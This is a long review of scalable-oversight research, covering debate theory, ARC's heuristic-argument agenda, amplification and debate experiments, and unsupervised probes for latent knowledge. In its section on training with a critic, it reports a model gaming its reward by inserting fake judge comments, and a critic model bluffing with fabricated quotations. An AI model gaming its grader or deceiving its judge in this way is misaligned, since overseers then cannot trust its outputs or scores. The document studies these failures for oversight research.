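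The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This keeps it safe but makes it less useful. A mathematical proof is a typical unstable argument, since a single wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

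Stability isn't the only condition:

- An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim she raises.
- Each claim must split into only a few smaller ones, because the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with their number. For ten claims it includes a factor of about a billion.
- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong.
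- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it builds him with a procedure that nobody could run, since each step needs the true answers.

The main theorem also had a mistake at first. According to a July 2026 revision, an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, using the probability of each claim given the others instead of the probability of each claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. A looser description, such as "arguments shouldn't depend too much on any one step", would have fit both definitions, and probably nobody would have noticed the difference.

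### Two results from 2026

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her smaller claims at random and continue the debate there.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the papers don't support her, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice claims only 50 of 99, a single false claim could reverse the majority, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive. For other kinds of argument, Bob solves a small optimization problem to find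 how often to pick each claim.

If the argument has several levels, Bob has to pick a false claim at each one. With ρ = 4 and five levels, each attempt has at least a 1 in 4⁵ = 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 attempts are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99, the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. One loss is enough to expose a liar, because an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses.

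This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Each side's honest strategy is also good against any opponent, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier.

Another proof shows that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only as a black box. With ρ = 4 at every step and five levels, any method that is right at least 90% of the time on such an argument must consult the oracle at least 820 times. This count includes Bob's own predictions of human judgment, so people wouldn't necessarily have to make all the judgments themselves. The number roughly quadruples with each extra level.

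The other result, from *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), casts doubt on the need for two debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a quick checker of anything in PSPACE, but the methods behind that theorem need a precise mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment. The 2018 debate theorem still works when part of the computation is a black box, which was a good reason to add a second debater.

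Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments change. In one of their protocols, the number of judgments is inversely proportional to that fraction. Robustness is close to stability, so stability seems to explain much of what people had attributed to the competition between debaters. However, Li and colleagues note that the single prover needs a computation fixed in advance, while their own debaters can decide how to split up a question as they go.

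### From ELK to heuristic arguments

ARC's later mathematics began with the "reason" for what a model does, an idea the ELK report had left vague. If people had an explanation of why the predictor usually predicts a diamond on the screen, they might notice that the explanation doesn't fit when a robber plays a perfect recording. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

Such an explanation can't be expected to be a strict proof, since nobody can prove much about a large neural network. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano and colleagues called for a general theory of careful guesses. If 30% of the houses on a street have a dog and 20% have a piano, a reasonable guess is that 6% have both, until someone gives a reason why dogs and pianos go together. A heuristic argument is a chain of such guesses, and a better argument can overturn it. *Estimating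 the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) credits the 2022 paper with posing the question of whether a general framework of this kind exists.

In 2025, ARC turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle, roughly the belief that whatever people can estimate by running a system on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by analysing how it works. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, illustrates the difference between sampling and ARC's kind of estimate with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone tests 1,000 numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the untested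 numbers are similar. ARC's kind of estimate starts at zero and treats the scores as unrelated, so the 1,000 results move it only to 40/2³⁰, which is still practically zero.

The distinction matters for safety because a model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Sampling would miss this, but an estimate based on how the model works might catch it.

ARC has made progress on networks with random weights. The 2026 paper on wide networks gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network. The method starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their mean and variance, and calculates how each layer changes them. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, both in theory and in experiments. ARC describes the result as an early step. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no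 latent knowledge to elicit. For small language models, an ARC researcher reported in a talk on *Low probability estimation* that methods that look inside the model beat naive sampling but lost to better methods that don't look inside.

A second line of work concerns whether explanations always exist. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC turned an informal idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which shuffle strings of zeros and ones without losing information. A circuit on nine bits has 64 inputs that end in three zeros. The chance that a random shuffle sends none of them to an output that also ends in three zeros is about 1 in 10,000, and for longer strings it quickly becomes negligible. If a large circuit does have this property, there should be a reason.

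According to the conjecture, when a circuit has the property, the reason is always short enough to write down and check. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a quick checking program that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right short piece of advice for that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits without the property whatever advice it is given.

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted this conjecture. ARC first tried a simpler version about triangles in random graphs, which turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. A proof would show that short explanations exist for one kind of circuit, but not how to find them or how to explain a trained network.

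Finding explanations may be the harder part. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, nobody could explain them afterwards. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as the network acquires its structure. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of this.

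David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raised another objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so an explanation of a language model has to accept them as given. But it might then also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as given, which could conceal deception. ARC replied in 2026 that it now accepts only facts about the data as given, and wants to explain everything the model computes from them. This answer is clearer, but it makes the task bigger. For example, the value of a queen in chess now needs an explanation, although ARC used to think it didn't.

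The part closest to ELK has advanced least. According to the 2026 account, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and it has mostly been deprioritized. The mathematics can't yet distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, even in a simplified vault. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

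### Human judges and trained models

In the debate theorems, the right answer to a basic question is whatever answer the oracle gives. In the caffeine example, Alice wins if she correctly predicts that three quarters of the raters will see a flaw in the study, whether or not it has one. If the raters share a prejudice against studies from small universities, an honest debater has to predict that prejudice, and the protocol still works exactly as proved. The 2023 paper leaves open the problem of judges who answer some questions wrongly, and the 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper still lists systematic human error among the problems to fix. Belief bias is therefore as much of a worry as it was in 2018, and measuring it requires experiments with people.

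The theorems also leave open which strategy a model will learn in training, even when they prove that an honest strategy exists and is the best way to play. Developers can at least use the proofs to decide what to measure. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain average score, and an Alice who is often wrong will fall short of it if Bob plays well enough. Developers could therefore use her score to check whether training has worked. But with ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed score is only 1/4,096, which would be hard to detect, and a poorly trained Bob would let a dishonest Alice reach it.

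Negative results are easier to carry over to real systems. If ideal debaters can't settle an unstable argument efficiently, real ones presumably can't either, unless they know something about the judge that the theorem leaves out. Li and colleagues see this as the most likely way past their limit, although they doubt that anyone could read human judgment like computer code. Chen and colleagues have a first result of this kind, showing that one prover can convince a checker who consults the oracle only once, if the oracle follows a simple enough algebraic formula. They hope to extend this to oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but nobody knows yet whether human judgment is one of them.

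## Experiments on amplification and debate, from toy tasks to language models

The amplification and debate papers of 2018 each report one small experiment, with a computer program in the human's place. Both leave tests with people and language models for later work. Researchers have since run many of those tests for debate, but only a few for amplification.

### Amplification on five puzzles

Iterated amplification starts with a model that answers at random, so a human working with copies of it may never produce answers worth learning from. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check the answers.

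Suppose eight people are passing a parcel, and each of them always passes it to the same person. Person 1 passes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while 6, 7 and 8 pass only among themselves. If person 1 starts with the parcel, who has it after 13 passes? If σ(x) is the person who receives the parcel from x, the question asks for σ¹³(x). The program that stands in for the human uses the rule

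σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

1. It asks the model, X, who has the parcel six passes after person 1. The right answer is person 2.
2. It asks X who has the parcel six passes after person 2. The right answer is person 3.
3. It looks up whom person 3 passes to, which is person 4.

The team answers "person 4", and X learns to give that answer in one step.

X can help only if it can already answer questions about six passes, which it learns to do from examples that the program splits into questions about three passes. For two or three passes the program needs only looked-up facts, so X learns these before longer ones. The puzzles also start with eight items and grow towards 64, one step at a time, whenever X predicts at least 85% of the team's answers.

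| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k steps? | Two runs of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, if x is defined from y and z? | Find y, find z, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that fit a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
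| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the way and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to x's group? | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the correct answers. Amplification needed modestly more training steps at worst, and about twice as much computation per question. They count this as a success, since they designed amplification for tasks without known answers.

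The larger difference is how much work an expert would have to do. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification took at most 24,000 calls to the program, because a second model learned to imitate it. At one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year, 24,000 calls would take an expert about ten weeks, while ten million answers would take more than 80 years. The difference would probably be smaller on a realistic task, because every split in these puzzles follows a short rule, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

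The experiment shows that a model can learn this way without an outside score, at least if the program always splits the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether people can split up hard questions, but argue that they probably can, because copies of X working together only have to do a little better than one copy. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can learn from them.

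### A debate in six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels to a judge who sees nothing else. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from four or six random pixels, and it doesn't change during the debates. It picks whichever claimed digit better fits the revealed pixels.

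| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the judge picks the true digit. Commitment makes a large difference. If the image shows a 4, a liar who has committed to "9" must defend it to the end, while an uncommitted liar can switch to 7 as soon as a pixel rules out 9. Irving and colleagues favored the committed liar somewhat by playing nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and counting a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked.

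Most of the successful lies involved 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was especially easy, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove the 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The comparison with random pixels is rather weak. A single honest helper who chose informative pixels would presumably beat random selection too, so the experiment doesn't show how much the second debater adds. It also doesn't test whether training leads to honest debaters, because the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and didn't learn.

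Irving and colleagues also had to simulate the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. They had no debaters that could think better than a person, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. They used the same idea in informal games between people, in which the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in ordinary language, and could each reveal one pixel. If Alice pointed out the cat's green eye, Bob might say that it was a blade of grass, and then have to explain why there was no green above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but left a formal test for later.

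### Few tests of decomposition

The best-known later test of decomposition is probably *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, which Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, published in 2021. Their model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. For about 5% of books, the final summary matched human-written summaries in quality.

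This improved on the 2018 experiment, because people supplied the training signal and the task had no correct answer that a computer could work out. But the procedure split every book in the same way, so nobody had to think of good subquestions. Another weakness is that if a remark in chapter 2 explains the ending, the model has to recognise the remark's importance before seeing the ending.

Later researchers mostly turned to debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists amplification among the proposed methods for supervising strong models, but all five earlier experiments it lists are on debate. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that splitting up complex tasks by hand is hard to scale, and proposes training a strong model to split them into subtasks easy enough for a human-level AI to judge. Humans would then no longer do the splitting, which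 is the step Christiano and colleagues most needed to test.

A more recent result suggests that splitting a question can also obscure its purpose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment where people delegated parts of a task to AI. Delegation helped with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely when the task was to detect deception. The subtasks elicited information about the topic of a conversation, but not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For example, someone checking a chat about a refund might ask one helper which product the customer bought and another what the refund policy says. Both helpers could answer correctly without anyone noticing that the assistant had talked the customer out of a valid claim.

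### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Most debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 still used debaters who knew more than the judge. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge verified quotations from it. For comparison, researchers use "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person sees only one side.

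Parrish and colleagues (2022) held debates of one or two turns between people, but these didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates, and their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after a consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help. Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

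Some of this gain may come from debaters finding the right quotation for the judge. But a judge of a superhuman system may have all the evidence and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included tasks where the judge was a weaker model than the debaters but saw the same material. The results for debate were more mixed on these tasks.

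None of these studies trained models through debate, as Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Anthropic tried this in 2023 without a significant gain in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first significant gain, again on questions about stories hidden from the judge. Debaters in that study had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas the original proposal let each debater choose what to defend.

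### Training with a critic

Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's score without improving its work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can reduce it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where one model's verdicts are the rewards for another. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics questions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the questions by itself and didn't change during training. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was grading work better than its own.

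One model plays both sides of the debate:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If six of the votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob was included, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

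Alice's peak accuracy on new questions was also slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%). A model that Kenton and colleagues rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. They consider this gain less important than the lack of a later fall in accuracy, and this seems right. A company that trains a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so it wouldn't know when to stop training.

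Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. Some of his objections were fair, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others were quibbles, such as whether a question meant real or complex numbers.

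Without a length limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Irving and colleagues had suggested short statements as a defence against manipulation in 2018, and they seem to have been necessary here. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, training by debate would probably end with the critic hacking the judge. The drawback is that some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

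They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff, making up quotations from Alice's solution and putting false claims in capital letters. Letting Alice reply helped a lot, making her almost as accurate with the weakened judge as she was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But Alice also began to use capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals.

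Kenton and colleagues also tried a simpler idea, asking Alice to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. This did worse than having no critic at all, as her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format left her less capacity for the mathematics. The result is a small reason for caution about any method that relies on arguments becoming easier to judge when divided into pieces.

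The study has important limits. Its questions have definite answers, unlike the ones for which people would most need debate. The judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob found a mistake in her reasoning, the answer could still be right, and the judge had to work out independently whether it was. The theoretical case for debate relies on the judge having an easier job.

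### How much does the second debater add?

Bob has two possible advantages over a judge who works alone. He can point out mistakes, and he can keep improving as Alice does. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tried to separate these advantages in 2026 without training any models. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then simulated training by favouring the solutions that won the judge's approval.

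Suppose a model writes two programs, one faulty and one sound. The judge thinks the faulty one is 90% likely to work and the sound one 80%, so a model that aims to please the judge picks the faulty one. Then a critic points out that the faulty program crashes on an empty list, and the judge lowers its rating to 40%. The sound program's rating drops only to 70%, so the model now picks that one.

On coding questions, favouring the judge's preferred solutions made the answers worse, and adding a critic fixed the problem. But choosing the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain over choosing critiques at random. Compared with simply giving the model more room to think, debate did better on coding and visual puzzles but worse on formal mathematical proofs.

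Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about improving the critic. In their preliminary experiments, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, since Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 questions and favoured the best of about ten attempts, whereas a full training run gives Alice far more time to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment treats the question as open.

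Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic helps. Their judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The gains below are measured against consultancy without a critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved by debaters | Solved by judge | Gain from debate |
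|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | None clear |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | None clear |

The debaters are better than the judge at solving the problems in all five rows, so this advantage alone doesn't explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge has to trace what the program does with that input, because it learns very little from noting only that the critic disagrees. They tested five pairs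 of models and present this explanation as a hypothesis.

When debate did help, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The experiments with language models have therefore mostly tested criticism, a much older and less ambitious idea than a debate that narrows a huge argument down to one checkable step. The finding about rebuttals is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which relies on debates with many rounds. In the debate about prime numbers, for example, a single critique would leave the judge with half of all the numbers to check.

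Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to the newer theory. They trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on tasks that required reasoning over long texts and had answers they could check. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Judges who start out wrong

In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested choosing a subject on which people tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a test much like this with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that US policy on them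 in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it limited an existing market.

Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The gain from debate is a little less impressive than it looks. The debate group started almost nine points below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two options, so its accuracy would have risen by that much even if the debates had only confused people into guessing. Better evidence comes from combining this group with other people who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group. After the debate, 61.3% of the combined answers were correct. Debate therefore probably moved people towards the truth, but it left many of them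 wrong.

Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This somewhat supports the debate paper's suggestion to combine judges' votes. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Language models were less reliable judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The instruction also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons,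 so conflicting instructions may partly explain why the debate didn't correct it.

This matters for training because no company could pay people to judge millions of debates. It would have to use models as judges, as Kenton and colleagues did. Their judge could at least try to redo the mathematics, whereas a model judging a factual dispute may have to rely only on what it learned in training.

All the debates in Carro and colleagues' study were about facts, and none required a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts in each subject check them. The experiment is a fair test of belief bias, one of the ten worries from 2018, but it doesn't test whether people can follow a debate about a proof thousands of pages long.

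### The claims of the posts and papers

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by Carro and several of the same co-authors, gives some support to the debate paper's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although they sometimes wrote more elaborate arguments when defending the opposite.

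Carro and colleagues found some evidence against the claim when three copies of the same model discussed a debate. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so the claim may depend a good deal on the judges.

Kenton and colleagues found another difficulty when they trained Bob with access to the correct answers and rewarded him when the judge reached the right verdict. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. An honest debater needs both skills, and the second seems harder to train.

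Irving and colleagues also hoped that training would lead both debaters to tell the truth, but so far Bob quibbles and bluffs. After training, people can use Alice's opening answers, which did become more accurate, and ignore Bob, so his bluffing may not matter much. But because Alice and Bob were the same model in this study, training also taught that model to bluff, and nobody has shown that it will bluff only when playing Bob.

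They also hoped that debaters would be about as capable as models without safety training. The debaters peaked at 74.7%, fairly close to the 77.3% reached by training on correct answers. Debate took more training, though, because half of each batch went to Bob's critiques and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable.

The amplification paper's claim that a model can learn without an outside score holds on the five puzzles, and the book summaries extend it to one task with real human judgment. No one has yet directly tested Christiano's larger claim from 2017, that every agent in the series would stay benign. The nearest experiment is on debate, by Kenton and colleagues. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training soon made her ignore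 the instruction, because correct answers earned more reward. They call this a relatively mild test. An agent that had learned bad aims during training, and had learned to hide them, would be much closer to what worried Christiano.

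## Experiments on latent knowledge in language models

The ELK report has no experiments, so other researchers had to turn its problem into something they could measure. This is difficult because they need to know the right answers to score a model's answers, which means the knowledge isn't hidden from people. Researchers have therefore hidden the answers from something else, such as a small classifier, a set of faulty sensors or a weaker model. That choice affects how closely an experiment matches the original problem.

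### Looking for truth without labels

The first well-known attempt came a year after the report. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The probe never saw an answer key. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe gives each a probability of being true, and training minimizes

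(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the smaller probability is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

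Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or choosing the ending that fits a story. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, after correcting its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on the correct answers | 83.7% |

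The new method closed about a quarter of the gap between the first row and the last. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, thought the headline gain of four points was too small. The method also isn't quite free of labels. Swapping the two probabilities in the cat example leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe can separate true statements from false ones without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test questions, so no probe could do worse than chance. They describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, but didn't use it in the evaluation.

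The test closest to ELK put absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by emitting eye beams. This had little effect on any model except UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore seems to contain knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. However, Burns and colleagues found that putting correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the odd text may have confused the model without causing it to imitate falsehoods.

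The experiment shows that a model's activations contain something correlated with the right answers, and that a probe can sometimes find it without labels. It doesn't show whether the probe is closer to the ELK report's direct translator or its human simulator. People can tell whether a film review is positive, so a probe that tracked the truth and one that tracked human opinion would get the same score. Burns and colleagues also list as a limitation that none of the models had a reason to lie.

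### The argument in Burns's post

In a separate LessWrong post the same month, Burns explained to readers interested in alignment why he had done this. The paper and the post both start from the premise that people can't reliably grade all of a model's output.

| Point | Paper | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters miss false answers | Main motivation | Main motivation |
| Models that know more than any person | Not discussed | The case that matters most |
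| Why results on today's models might carry over | Not discussed | The method never uses human knowledge, so passing the human level may not matter to it |
| The probe might find "what a human would say" | Not discussed | One of three main worries |
| A plan for finding the model's own beliefs | Only a way to tell "true" from "false" | List the candidates, then eliminate |
| Relation to ELK | Same problem, but empirical instead of worst-case | The same |

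Most of the case for caring about the result is in the second and third rows. A four-point gain on film reviews has little practical use, but if Burns is right that an unsupervised method treats easy and superhuman questions alike, success on the easy ones is some evidence about the superhuman ones. In the post, he says the paper does not show that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, or that anyone could distinguish such beliefs from what a human would say.

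His plan for telling them apart was to have researchers search for every feature that behaves consistently, and he guessed they would find only a few. A future model might represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true, but it would have little use for a permanent record of whether Bill Gates would think so. Even 1,024 candidates would be manageable, because ten yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one out. One such fact could come from questions too hard for any person. A feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on those, while the model's own belief should be confident.

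Burns also worried that a model's superhuman knowledge might have no connection to language. For example, a program that plays Go brilliantly may have no representation of the English sentence "White is winning". A commenter on the post considered this the most serious difficulty. The commenter thought the main question was whether reporting the truth is simpler for a probe than giving whatever answer fits the training data, and that whether to use labels mattered less. The commenter considered it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave his own, somewhat broader version of the hypothesis a 75–80% chance of being true.

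The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper by Burns and colleagues as a poster in 2023. Its reviewers could assess the method without taking a view on superhuman models. The rest of Burns's case was easy to find, unlike the argument missing from the 2018 amplification paper, because he published it within days in a blog post whose title included the paper's. It also reached the formal literature a year later, in a paper written to refute it.

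### What the probe actually finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always certain, so the loss is zero. Consistency therefore can't distinguish knowledge from other properties.

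The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be simple or that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the same kinds of questions.

- They ended half of the film reviews with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.
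- They added a sentence giving the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. The probes learned her opinion and ignored the review.
- They described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, without stating her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers about companies that Alice would give. Two simpler methods stayed accurate.

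The probes in the third experiment differed only in their random starting values, so a researcher was about equally likely to recover the truth or Alice's prejudice. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on improving the method, also found that the method's success varies widely between runs, datasets and models.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in their second experiment may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the statement, which doesn't require representing what Alice believes. The result still counts against the method, because either way the probe wasn't tracking the content of the review.

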